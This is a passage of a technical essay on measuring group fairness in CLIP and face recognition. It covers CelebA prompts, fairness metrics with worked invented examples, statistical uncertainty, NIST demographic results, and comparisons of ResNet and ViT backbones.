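"Dark hair" appears in many of CLIP's training captions, but it doesn't cover everyone who is non-blond in CelebA, since that group also includes people with grey hair, red hair or no hair. A bald man is then classified by whether his image matches "blond hair" or "dark hair" more closely. Since most bald people are men, the resulting mistakes will fall mostly on men.

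"Not blond" covers the right people but has a different problem. Captions seldom describe what is missing from a picture, so CLIP had little opportunity to learn what "not" does. The vector for "hair that is not blond" probably lies close to the one for "blond hair", in which case small accidents of wording can decide the answer. Here are some invented similarities for three photographs:

| Photograph | "Blond hair" | "Dark hair" | "Hair that is not blond" |
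|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.215 |
| Grey-haired man | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.212 |
| Dark-haired woman | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.221 |

Changing the labels can change which group has the errors, even with the same images and model. When the labels are "blond" and "dark", CLIP misclassifies both men but not the woman. With "blond" and "not blond", it misclassifies only the woman.

Real results also depend on the prompts. Zhang and Ré tried prompts that name the group as well as the answer, like "a waterbird on a land background". On CelebA's hair-colour test, these prompts raised worst-cell accuracy by 10.3 percentage points with a ViT-L/14 backbone but lowered it by 3.2 points with a ResNet-50. With ordinary prompts, they report 62.1% worst-cell accuracy for the ViT-L/14, while Dehdashtian and colleagues report 72.8% in *FairerCLIP* for the same backbone and test. Different prompts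 are the most likely reason, although neither paper explains the difference. Zhang and Ré list the prompt "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair" for CelebA, but not the prompt they compared it with, so a reader can't repeat the test exactly.

One way around the problem is to write several prompts for people who aren't blond, such as prompts for brown, black, grey and red hair and for bald heads, and to label an image "not blond" if any of them scores highest. Each additional prompt gives "not blond" another chance to score highest, so CLIP will classify fewer people as blond in both groups. You can use the validation images to test whether this helps.

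### Why the test images can't choose the prompt

Suppose a tester writes ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 75% on blond men. On the 180 blond men in the test split, the measured accuracies would vary around 75% with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the prompts made their mistakes independently, the highest of the ten measured accuracies would be about five points too high on average. In practice the overestimate is smaller because most prompts fail on the same difficult photographs, but the bias is always upward.

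Zhang and Ré avoid this by choosing the prompt template with the best worst-cell accuracy on the validation split. That split has only 182 blond men, so they may not have found the best template, but the chosen template's test score is still a fair estimate.

Choosing a prompt this way uses the hair and gender labels of up to 19,867 images. "Zero-shot" then means only that the network wasn't trained on CelebA, and it is a bit unfair to compare the results with those of a prompt written without looking at any labels. Publishing the scores of two or three other sensible prompts also helps. If rewording the prompt shrinks a gap from 15 points to 5, the gap reflects the prompt at least as much as it reflects CLIP.

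### Calculating every measure from one table

The cell sizes below are those of CelebA's test split. The accuracies are made up, and I have rounded the counts to whole people.

| Cell | Images | Accuracy | Predicted blond | Predicted not blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 2,480 | 90% | 2,232 | 248 |
| Blond men | 180 | 75% | 135 | 45 |
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 85% | 1,465 | 8,302 |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 95% | 377 | 7,158 |

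In the formulas, Y is the true label (1 for blond and 0 for not blond), Ŷ is the prediction and S is the group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = men) is the share of blond men that the classifier labels blond.

The classifier is right for 17,827 of the 19,962 images, so its overall accuracy, P(Ŷ = Y), is 89.3%. Two measures compare this with the cell where it does worst:

Worst-cell accuracy = lowest value of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, S = s) over all cells = 75.0%

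Average-to-worst gap = overall accuracy − worst-cell accuracy = 89.3 − 75.0 = 14.3 points

The between-group accuracy gap ignores hair colour and compares all women with all men:

Between-group accuracy gap = |P(Ŷ = Y | S = women) − P(Ŷ = Y | S = men)|

The classifier is right for 10,534 of 12,247 women (86.0%) and 7,293 of 7,715 men (94.5%), which makes a gap of 8.5 points.

The other three measures look at how often the classifier says "blond". In their work on trade-offs, Dehdashtian and colleagues define them like this:

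EOD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = men)|

Equalized odds difference = ½ × (EOD + |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = men)|)

DPV = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = men)|

The EOD uses only people who are blond. The classifier correctly labels 90% of blond women and 75% of blond men, so the EOD is 15 points. The equalized odds difference also includes false positives. The classifier wrongly labels 15% of non-blond women and 5% of non-blond men as blond, a difference of 10 points, so the equalized odds difference is the average of 15 and 10, or 12.5 points. The DPV doesn't use the true labels. The classifier labels 3,697 women (30.2%) and 512 men (6.6%) as blond, so the DPV is 23.6 points. A perfect classifier would have a DPV of 17.9 points on these images, so mistakes account for 5.7 points.

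The measures disagree about who is worse off. The classifier is better at finding blond women than blond men, but it is right about men more often overall. Each group's accuracy is an average of its two cells, weighted by how common blond hair is in the group:

Women: 0.202 × 90% + 0.798 × 85% = 86.0%

Men: 0.023 × 75% + 0.977 × 95% = 94.5%

Poor accuracy on blond men hardly affects the overall accuracy for men, because so few men are blond. Different base rates can even create an accuracy gap by themselves. If the classifier were right for 75% of blond people and 95% of non-blond people in both genders, the EOD and the equalized odds difference would be zero, but accuracy would still be about 3.6 points lower for women. I would therefore not use the accuracy gap alone when base rates differ this much.

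None of these measures shows how often a positive prediction is right. Dehdashtian and colleagues mention a family of fairness criteria that does, called sufficiency, but they don't use it. In the example, 60% of the women whom the classifier labels blond are blond, compared with 26% of the men. This difference matters little for hair colour, but it would matter a lot if a positive prediction led to someone being searched or turned away.

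Publishing the eight counts in the last two columns lets readers calculate any of these measures. Papers often report only overall accuracy and worst-cell accuracy, which aren't enough to calculate the EOD.

### When there are more than two groups

With two groups, there is one difference to report for each true label. With four, such as young women, older women, young men and older men, there are six. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, summarise them in two ways. Both start from the share of people with true label k in group g whom the classifier gets right:

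Average EOD = average over k of (largest difference between any two groups)

Maximum EOD = largest over k of (average difference over all pairs of groups)

"Average" and "maximum" refer to what happens across the labels, and the opposite happens across the groups. Take these invented accuracies:

| | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
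| Blond | 92% | 84% | 78% | 66% | 14.0 | 26 |
| Not blond | 84% | 88% | 95% | 95% | 6.7 | 11 |

The average EOD is (26 + 11) / 2 = 18.5 points and the maximum EOD is 14.0, so the average is larger than the maximum. Neither figure shows that the classifier's true positive rate for blond hair is 26 points lower for older men than for young women.

With only two groups and two labels, the average EOD equals the equalized odds difference, and the maximum EOD is the larger of the two differences being averaged. In the worked table they are 12.5 and 15.

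Lian and colleagues report an average EOD of 25.1 and a maximum EOD of 45.0 for unmodified CLIP on blond hair with these four groups. Those figures can't both come from their formulas, because the average difference among four groups is at most two-thirds of the largest one. A maximum EOD of 45.0 would require a difference of at least 67.5 points for one of the labels, and the average EOD would then be at least 33.8. Their code probably calculates something slightly different from the paper's formulas. Publishing the accuracy of every cell, along with the largest difference for each label, is safer.

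Papers on CLIP often also report MaxSkew, a measure for image search rather than classification. To calculate it, divide each group's share of the top search results by its share of the whole collection, then take the logarithm of the largest ratio.

### One classifier, several "gaps"

Papers define "group" and "gap" differently. Zhang and Ré and *FairerCLIP* use "group" for what I call a cell, and their "gap" is overall accuracy minus the accuracy in the worst cell. For the classifier in the worked table, they would report a worst-group accuracy of 75.0% and a gap of 14.3 points. Tan and colleagues use "group" for all women or all men. For the same predictions, they would report a "Worst" of 86.0% and a "Gap" of 8.5, which makes the classifier look much fairer.

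Tan and colleagues also turn two of the differences into scores by subtracting them from 100, so that higher is better. The equalized odds difference of 12.5 becomes 87.5, and the DPV of 23.6 becomes 76.4. They mark the direction with an arrow when they introduce the measures but not in their results tables, so a reader who looks only at the tables can easily get the direction wrong. Before comparing two papers, readers need to know how many groups each one has, whether its average covers all images, and whether higher or lower is better.

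### Useless classifiers with no gap

A classifier can have a small gap because it is equally bad for everyone. Compare the example with a program that calls every person blond and with one that tosses a fair coin:

| | Example | Always "blond" | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.3% | 13.3% | 50% |
| Worst-cell accuracy | 75.0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average-to-worst gap | 14.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
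| Between-group accuracy gap | 8.5 | 17.9 | 0 |
| EOD | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DPV | 23.6 | 0 | 0 |

The program that always predicts "blond" correctly labels 100% of blond women and blond men, so its EOD is zero. It gives everyone a positive prediction, so its DPV is zero too. Its average-to-worst gap is one point smaller than the example's, because its overall accuracy is so low that the worst group's accuracy can't be far below it. The coin toss has no gap on any measure, apart from random variation.

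A model can score well on equalized odds and still be inaccurate. Tan and colleagues tested BLIP-2, another model that matches pictures with text, on wavy hair in CelebA. It was right for 47.4% of the images, which is worse than a coin toss, but scored 97.2 out of 100 on equalized odds. An ordinary network trained on CelebA was right for 86.6% but scored only 81.9, so ranking the two by equalized odds would favor BLIP-2. BLIP-2's accuracy also differed by 18.1 points between women and men. Since it treated women and men with the same kind of hair almost alike, most of that difference must come from giving one answer too often, combined with the different base rates of wavy hair.

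A tester can also approach the useless classifier gradually, by predicting "blond" whenever the blond prompt comes within some margin of winning. As this margin grows, the classifier finds nearly all the blond people in both groups, so the EOD shrinks towards zero. The classifier also labels more and more dark-haired people "blond", but the EOD doesn't include those mistakes.

A gap should always appear next to overall accuracy and worst-cell accuracy. Of the measures here, worst-cell accuracy is the hardest to improve by making a classifier worse. With two possible answers, a classifier that ignores the picture gets at most 50% in its worst cell, so a score well above that means the classifier has learned something about every group. Worst-cell accuracy doesn't show which group is ahead, so it doesn't replace the EOD.

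### How far could chance move these figures?

The 180 blond men in the test split are a sample. Another 180 would have given a somewhat different accuracy, even with the same classifier. If the images are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a result of 75% on 180 images, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 180), or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the result is 75% plus or minus about 6 points. For a result of 90% on the 2,480 blond women, the interval is plus or minus 1.2 points.

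There are few images of blond men, so any measure that depends on them is uncertain. The EOD of 15 points could plausibly be as low as 9 or as high as 21. The average-to-worst gap is also uncertain by about 6 points, and the equalized odds difference by about 3. Measures that pool all the images of a group are much more precise, with a margin of about one point for the DPV and the between-group accuracy gap, and 0.4 for overall accuracy.

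Getting the margin for blond men down to 2 points would take about 1,800 of them, but CelebA has only 1,749 across all three splits. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't train on CelebA's labels, so a tester can evaluate it on both the training and test images and use only the validation images to choose prompts. This gives 1,567 blond men and a margin of 2.1 points, but the result is no longer directly comparable with published scores for the test split. This approach also doesn't work for a linear probe, which has already learned from the training images.

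Chance also makes the EOD positive when there is no real gap, because the EOD is an absolute value and random differences in either direction count as a gap. If a classifier found 90% of blond people in both groups in the long run, its measured EOD on this test split would still average nearly 2 points. Reporting the signed difference, women minus men, avoids this bias and also shows which group the classifier does better on.

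### The bootstrap, and why to draw people

The formula above works for a single accuracy. For more complicated measures, such as the lowest of four accuracies, testers usually use the bootstrap. The tester draws 19,962 images at random from the test split, with replacement, and recalculates every measure on them. After repeating this about 2,000 times, the tester takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the values for each measure.

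Drawing single images makes the range too narrow, because CelebA has about 20 pictures of each person. If CLIP misses a man's dark-blond hair in one photograph, it will probably miss it in the next, so the second photograph adds little new evidence. The tester instead draws people, picking as many identity numbers as there are people in the test split, at random with replacement, and including all of a person's pictures each time that person comes up. CelebA's identity numbers contain some errors, but they are accurate enough for this.

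The difference can be large. If each person has m pictures in a cell, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on two pictures of the same person, then n images are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that the 180 pictures show 45 blond men, four of each, and that ρ is 0.5. They are then worth 180 / 2.5 = 72 independent pictures, and the margin grows from 6 points to 10. I made up the 45 and the 0.5, but a tester can count the men and let the bootstrap take care of the correlation.

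Lian and colleagues use a bootstrap but don't say whether they resampled images or people. They also call the number after each "±" a variance, where most papers give a standard deviation. For their four groups on CelebA, that number is 0.3 for both the average and the maximum EOD. If it is a standard deviation in percentage points, it looks far too small for a test that divides 180 blond men by age.

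### What "± 0.0" means

Some papers print "± 0.0" after zero-shot results because they report the standard deviation over repeated runs, and zero-shot CLIP gives the same predictions for the same images and prompts every time. Zhang and Ré, for example, ran each method three times with different random seeds, the numbers that control random choices such as a network's starting weights. The standard deviation for zero-shot CLIP would be zero for a group of any size, including the 180 blond men in the test, so it does not show how precise a group's accuracy estimate is.

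For a trained classifier, this kind of error bar shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on which people happen to be in the test set.

It also leaves out the choice of prompt. For zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré report a worst-cell accuracy of 74.0% ± 0.0, and *FairerCLIP* reports 75.9% ± 0.0. Both used CelebA's official test split, so they tested on the same people, and the difference probably comes from the prompts or from how the images were prepared.

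## Measuring group differences in face recognition

A face recognition test counts errors over pairs of photographs rather than single photographs. Testers can also evaluate CLIP this way, without text prompts, by comparing its vectors for the two images.

### Two error rates at one threshold

For a group g and a similarity threshold T, the rates of the two possible errors are:

False match rate (FMR) = different-person pairs in g that score T or higher / all different-person pairs in g

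False non-match rate (FNMR) = same-person pairs in g that score below T / all same-person pairs in g

Suppose a tester scores a million different-person pairs and 10,000 same-person pairs for each gender, and gets these invented results at a single threshold:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 1,000 | 100 |
| FMR | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| False non-matches | 150 | 200 |
| FNMR | 1.5% | 2.0% |

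The FMR gap is only 0.09 percentage points, but a false match is ten times as likely for women as for men. Ratios are therefore more useful than differences for rates this small, but their size depends on what the rate is compared with. The women's rate is 10 times the lowest rate, 3.2 times the geometric mean of the two rates and 1.8 times their arithmetic mean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results for commercial and research algorithms, lists all three kinds of ratio, so readers have to check which one a headline is based on.

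Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. With a slightly higher threshold for women, the tester could bring their FMR down to 0.01% and close that gap. But a real system normally has one threshold for everyone because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out, it usually can't adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. Testing each group at its own best threshold measures how well the network tells that group's members apart, but it can miss a large difference in how often the deployed system makes false matches.

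### Searching a gallery of 10,000 people

Tiny error rates matter when a system compares one picture with a whole gallery, such as a watch list. If the person isn't in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is the size of the gallery times the FMR. Take a gallery of 10,000 people, all from the same group as the person being searched for, and the rates from the table:

Men: 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 false match

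Women: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false matches

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. That gives 63% for men and almost 100% for women. In a gallery of 100 people, the chances would be 1.0% and 9.5%. With the same network, a false match is therefore nearly ten times as likely for women as for men in the small gallery, but only 1.6 times as likely in the large one, where most searches produce a false match for both groups.

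The mix of people in the gallery also affects each group's chance of a false match. NIST gives an example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. A woman who isn't in the gallery has about an 18% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

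These formulas don't work for search systems that adjust their scores to the gallery or use an index to avoid comparing the picture with everyone in it. A tester has to run actual searches on those systems.

### Making the pairs from CelebA

CelebA's identity numbers determine whether two pictures form a same-person or different-person pair. The "Male" and "Young" columns divide the pairs into groups.

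Different-person pairs should come from within a group. Suppose a tester compares every picture in the test split with pictures of everyone else. About 61% of the test images show women. If the FMR is 0.1% within each gender and zero between genders, the women's rate is about 0.061% and the men's is 0.039%. The women's rate is 1.6 times the men's only because the test split has more images of women. NIST avoids this by comparing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

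The test split's 7,715 images labelled "Male" form almost 30 million pairs, but at about 20 pictures per person, they show only some 385 men. Two men who look alike could produce about 400 false matches, one for each combination of their pictures. At an FMR of 0.003%, a level that NIST uses in its tests, the tester would expect only about 890 false matches among all the men's pairs, so a single pair of lookalikes could account for nearly half of them.

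CelebA's duplicate identities can also inflate the false match rate. One man listed under two spellings of his name could add as many as 400 false matches. Nearly all the known duplicates have non-Western names, so they could make a system look biased against non-Western people. Before publishing a false match rate, a tester should check by hand the highest-scoring pairs labeled as different people.

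### When one person's labels disagree

CelebA assigns group labels to individual pictures, but a verification test needs a group for each pair of pictures. If annotators labelled one of a man's 20 pictures (5%) "not Male", 19 of his 190 pairs (10%) contain both labels. For "Male", the simplest fix is to use Liu and Guo's majority label after a tester has checked by hand that the conflict is a mistake.

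A majority vote works badly for "Young", because people age. If an actress has 14 pictures labelled "Young" and 6 that aren't, they form 91 young pairs, 15 not-young pairs and 84 mixed pairs. The mixed pairs probably include many pictures taken years apart, which are harder to match. If the FNMR were 2% for pairs with matching labels and 10% for mixed ones, her overall rate would be 5.5%, but a tester who threw out the mixed pairs would report 2%. It's better to report mixed pairs as a separate group, although some will be mixed only because an annotator made a mistake.

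Sex labels in official records can also conflict. In the gallery NIST uses for its demographic searches, 0.2% of people have photographs with different recorded sexes. NIST suggests that typing errors or changes in the sex a person reported may explain this.

### Celebrities the network already knows

A fair test of face recognition uses strangers, and celebrities often aren't strangers to a network trained on pictures from the internet. Suppose that a network's FNMR is 5% for people it has never seen and 1% for people in its training data, regardless of gender. If the training data included 80% of the men in the test but only 40% of the women, the results would be:

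Men: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

Women: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%

The error rate for women is nearly twice that for men, even though the network performs equally well on men and women it wasn't trained on. Splitting CelebA so that no person appears in both the training and test sets doesn't solve this problem if the backbone was trained on the test people's faces in another dataset.

CLIP has this problem, as its ability to name CelebA's celebrities showed. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, give fuller results of that test, which used about 8,000 pictures:

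| Backbone | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50x64 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |

The ResNets here are enlarged versions of CLIP's ResNet-50. Random guessing would score 1% with 100 names and 0.05% with 2,000. Agarwal and colleagues expect later models to need fewer pictures of a person to match their face to a name, which would extend the privacy risk beyond celebrities.

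They report no results by group and write that the nature of the dataset kept them from controlling for race, gender or age. They could have split the results by the "Male" and "Young" labels, but a gap would have been hard to interpret. If CLIP named more of the men, the men might have been more famous. A tester could still use the naming test as a filter, comparing CLIP's error rates on people it can and can't name, and putting more trust in the group gaps among those it can't. Failing to name someone doesn't prove that CLIP wasn't trained on photos of that person, but it makes that more likely.

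### Dooley and colleagues' search for a fairer network

The best-known fairness study of face recognition on CelebA is *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), which is about network design. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues trained 29 existing designs on gender-balanced parts of CelebA and of VGGFace2, a set of 3.1 million pictures of 9,131 people. They also varied the training settings, for 355 training runs in all.

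They tested identification without a threshold. For each test picture, they checked whether the closest other picture showed the same person, and counted an error if it didn't. The picture's rank is the number of pictures of other people that are closer than the nearest picture of the right person, so a correct answer has rank zero. Their main fairness measure was

Rank disparity = |average rank for men − average rank for women|

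A group can have a worse average rank but a lower error rate. If four women have ranks 0, 0, 0 and 8, and four men have ranks 0, 0, 2 and 2, the women's average rank is 2 and the men's is 1, but the system made one error on the women and two on the men. Ranks also tend to grow with the number of pictures in the test, so comparing them between datasets is risky.

Among networks with an error below 30%, accuracy was a poor predictor of fairness. The correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. The training data had equal numbers of men and women, so a gender imbalance in that data can't be the only cause of the disparities.

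Dooley and colleagues then let a search program called SMAC look for designs with both low error and low disparity. It started from an existing design, the Dual Path Network (DPN), and could fill each of three positions in its repeating block with one of nine operations. That makes 729 designs, and the program could also change the training settings. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Network | Error | Rank disparity |
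|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SMAC_680, found by the search | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | ArcFace, a standard method | 11.30% | 4.6 |
| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301, found by the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |

The improvement on CelebA looks large, but its size is uncertain because the paper's text puts ArcFace's error at 4.35% instead of 11.30%. On VGGFace2, the searched design reduced an already small disparity by 0.04, and the ordinary DPN made slightly fewer errors. (Another table in the paper gives the DPN an error of 3.98%, which would reverse that order.)

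The paper also highlights a rank disparity of 0.03, which one searched network reached when combined with an older method that deliberately mislabels some training pictures. I would be wary of that number, since the same method raised the disparity of the other two searched CelebA networks from about 2 to 4.50 and 5.46.

Much of the gain carried over to other datasets. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the three searched networks trained on CelebA scored between 94.2% and 95.0%, against 91.1% for the better of two DPNs. On AgeDB, which records people's ages, they reached about 80%, against 68%. The largest accuracy gap between AgeDB's age groups was 19.6, 20.1 and 26.5 points for the searched networks and 27.2 and 31.3 for the DPNs. The smaller gaps are encouraging because the search had used only gender, but 20 points is still very large. On RFW, which divides people by race, no existing design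 beat the searched ones on both error and fairness, whichever of five fairness measures Dooley and colleagues used.

They conclude that bias is inherent in network designs. The results show that design and training settings matter, but the experiments didn't vary who was in the training data enough to show whether that matters more or less. The experiments also used no threshold, so a low rank disparity doesn't guarantee equal false match rates in a deployed system.

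### CLIP on RFW and BFW

Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, in *Mitigating Bias with Words* (2025), tested CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on pairs of faces. All three had ViT-B/16 backbones. The pairs came from Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has a separate test for each of four racial groups, and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which has equal-sized groups by race and gender. These are the accuracies of the unmodified models:

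| Model and dataset | African or Black | Asian | Caucasian or White | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, RFW | 70.75% | 69.73% | 79.32% | 68.98% |
| OpenCLIP, RFW | 69.37% | 68.60% | 79.95% | 69.72% |
| SigLIP, RFW | 58.17% | 64.17% | 71.62% | 65.98% |
| CLIP, BFW | 84.49% | 82.36% | 86.31% | 84.85% |
| OpenCLIP, BFW | 86.01% | 80.49% | 86.35% | 83.97% |
| SigLIP, BFW | 79.52% | 78.27% | 80.54% | 80.57% |

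All three models did best on white people, apart from a near tie for SigLIP on BFW. The size of the gap depended heavily on the dataset. OpenCLIP was 10.6 points less accurate for African than for Caucasian people on RFW, but only 0.3 points less accurate for Black than for White people on BFW.

On BFW, all three were also less accurate for women:

| Model | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.58% | 86.43% | 3.9 points |
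| OpenCLIP | 81.48% | 86.93% | 5.5 points |
| SigLIP | 78.60% | 80.85% | 2.3 points |

SigLIP has the smallest gender gap but the lowest accuracy for both genders, so it is not the best choice. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. CLIP was wrong about 17.4% of the women's pairs, but that figure doesn't show whether it matched photos of different women or failed to match photos of the same woman.

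Chettaoui and colleagues also tried to reduce the information about race in the vectors by adding text vectors for the racial groups that CLIP had not chosen for a face. On RFW, this cut the difference between CLIP's best and worst groups from 10.3 points to 9.4. CLIP was still wrong about more than a quarter of the pairs, so it is poor at face recognition for all groups.

### What NIST finds with government photographs

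The best public evidence on the systems people encounter comes from NIST, which tests algorithms that developers submit. Its latest results still show large differences between demographic groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that the ranking of the top algorithms has changed but the gaps have persisted.

Some gaps are very large. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed false match rates for one algorithm at a threshold that gives about 1 false match in 33,000 overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. For the same algorithm and threshold, NIST puts the rate for two Nigerian women over 65 at about 1 in 72. At that rate, each search of a gallery of 10,000 such women would produce about 139 false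 matches on average, compared with 0.4 for a gallery of the same number of young Polish men.

NIST also runs real searches, using a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs. For one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. Part of this difference arises because the gallery has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. NIST estimates the underlying FMR by dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery, which leaves a difference of about 60 times. Other algorithms do far better. For one of them, every group's rate was no more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

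False matches are generally more common for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the very young and the old, though NIST notes exceptions. Differences in false non-matches are much smaller, and NIST attributes them largely to problems in the photographs, such as underexposed dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent portraits, because an algorithm can give systematically higher scores to pairs of different people from one group. One likely reason is that its training data had too few people from that group.

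These tests deserve more weight than CelebA for several reasons:

- **Size.** The searches used 858,098 pictures of 654,431 people. CelebA's test split has about 1,000 people, too few to measure rates like 1 in 33,000 reliably for each group.
- **Unseen pictures.** NIST keeps its test images away from developers. For its 2019 study, NIST took 18.27 million images from State Department, Homeland Security and FBI databases, and none from the internet.
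- **Recorded groups.** Sex, age and country of birth come from official records, while CelebA's annotators guessed from the picture.
- **Realistic conditions.** Many of the photographs come from visa applications and border crossings, where governments use face recognition, and the thresholds are as strict as those that real systems need.

NIST's demographic leaderboard uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration, such as the United States and France, so it can't show how an algorithm performs on Black Americans. Critics also object that NIST's pictures are higher quality than those from street or shop cameras. NIST replies that its good pictures already reveal large differences in false matches, and that poor ones could make the differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm.

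An operator therefore still has to test its own system with its own cameras and gallery. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group from false matches, but the system will fail to recognise people more often in every group.

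## How ResNet-50 and vision transformer backbones compare

Whether ResNet-50 or the vision transformer is fairer depends on the attribute being predicted and on how the researcher gets a prediction from the backbone. Most published comparisons on CelebA are between CLIP's ResNet-50 and its ViT-L/14. The clearest comparisons use models without debiasing, because a debiasing method can help one backbone more than another.

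### Two targets and three ways to predict them

In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested both backbones on predicting blond hair, with women and men as the groups. They used zero-shot prompts, a linear probe and an adapter, which is a small network that adjusts an image's vector before CLIP compares it with the prompts. Zhang and Ré's adapter reduces the vector to 128 numbers and then expands it again. Probes and adapters both learn from CelebA's training labels while the backbone stays frozen.

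| Blond hair | ResNet-50, overall | ResNet-50, worst cell | ViT-L/14, overall | ViT-L/14, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompts | 82.3% | 75.9% | 87.6% | 72.8% |
| Linear probe | 94.8% | 13.1% | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| Adapter | 94.7% | 41.9% | 94.3% | 40.0% |

With prompts, the ViT-L/14 is more accurate overall, but the ResNet-50 does slightly better in its worst cell. With a linear probe, the ViT-L/14 is 17 points ahead in the worst cell, although its score of 30% is still very low. With an adapter, there is no real difference between the two, since worst-cell scores varied by about five points between training runs.

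Zhang and Ré ran the same kind of test on trained classifiers. Their worst-cell accuracy with a probe was 11.9% for the ResNet-50 and 28.3% for the ViT-L/14, while with an adapter it was 36.1% and 36.7%. Both papers therefore find a large advantage for the ViT-L/14 with a probe and almost none with an adapter.

For high cheekbones, the ranking changes again:

| High cheekbones | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, EOD | ViT-L/14, accuracy | ViT-L/14, EOD |
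|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompts | 50.5% | 5.8 | 48.8% | 2.8 |
| Linear probe | 84.8% | 19.0 | 84.8% | 14.0 |
| Adapter | 85.3% | 11.0 | 84.6% | 14.0 |

The first row doesn't help in choosing a backbone because both models perform at about chance. With a probe, the two are equally accurate and the ViT-L/14 has the smaller gender gap, but with an adapter, the ResNet-50 has the smaller gap and is slightly more accurate. The label is so unreliable that some of these differences may come from how each backbone picks up the cues annotators responded to, such as smiles.

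Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that the ViT-L/14's vectors contain more information about the correct answer than the ResNet-50's. To check, they measured how strongly each backbone's vectors depend on the answer and on the group attribute, using HSIC, which is zero when two variables are independent. The ViT-L/14 scored higher for the answer (0.185 against 0.142) and lower for the group attribute (0.239 against 0.382), which would explain why a probe on it relies less on gender. However, the measurements come from Waterbirds, where the group attribute is the background, so they are only indirect evidence about hair colour and gender. On a second measure, kernel canonical covariance, the backbones also differed for the answer (0.827 against 0.756) but were almost equal for the background (0.866 against 0.886).

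### The other CLIP backbones

Zhang and Ré tested seven CLIP backbones, three of them ResNets and four of them ViTs. For CelebA they give exact zero-shot figures for only two. The ResNet-50 had an overall accuracy of 81.9% and a worst-cell accuracy of 74.0%, and the ViT-L/14 had 71.9% and 62.1%. The other backbones appear only as points on a chart. (Their introduction gives the ResNet-50 a worst-group accuracy of 6.0% on CelebA, but their results table shows that this figure belongs to an animal dataset called Living-17.)

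They do give figures for five of the seven on Waterbirds:

| Backbone | Overall accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.0% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.8% | 47.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.3% | 25.7% |

The best and worst backbones in the last column are both ViTs, 21 points apart, and the two ResNets fall between them. This suggests that the choice between ResNet and ViT isn't what matters most. The order isn't stable either. *FairerCLIP* reports higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for ViT-L/14 (45.3%) than for ResNet-50 (39.6%).

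The CelebA results may not follow the same pattern, since birds and backgrounds are a different problem from hair and gender. But the table suggests that results from one ViT may not hold for others.

### Groups by gender and age

Lian and colleagues compared how well the same two backbones recognized blond hair in young women, older women, young men and older men. They combined CelebA's validation and test splits, which gave them 39,829 images and about twice as many blond men as the test split alone. They also tested 18 occupations from FACET, comparing only women and men. They reported the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the people with an attribute and is usually right when it labels someone as having it.

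| | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour, F1 | 60.7 | 54.0 |
| CelebA hair colour, average EOD | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| CelebA hair colour, maximum EOD | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| FACET occupations, F1 | 59.2 | 70.8 |
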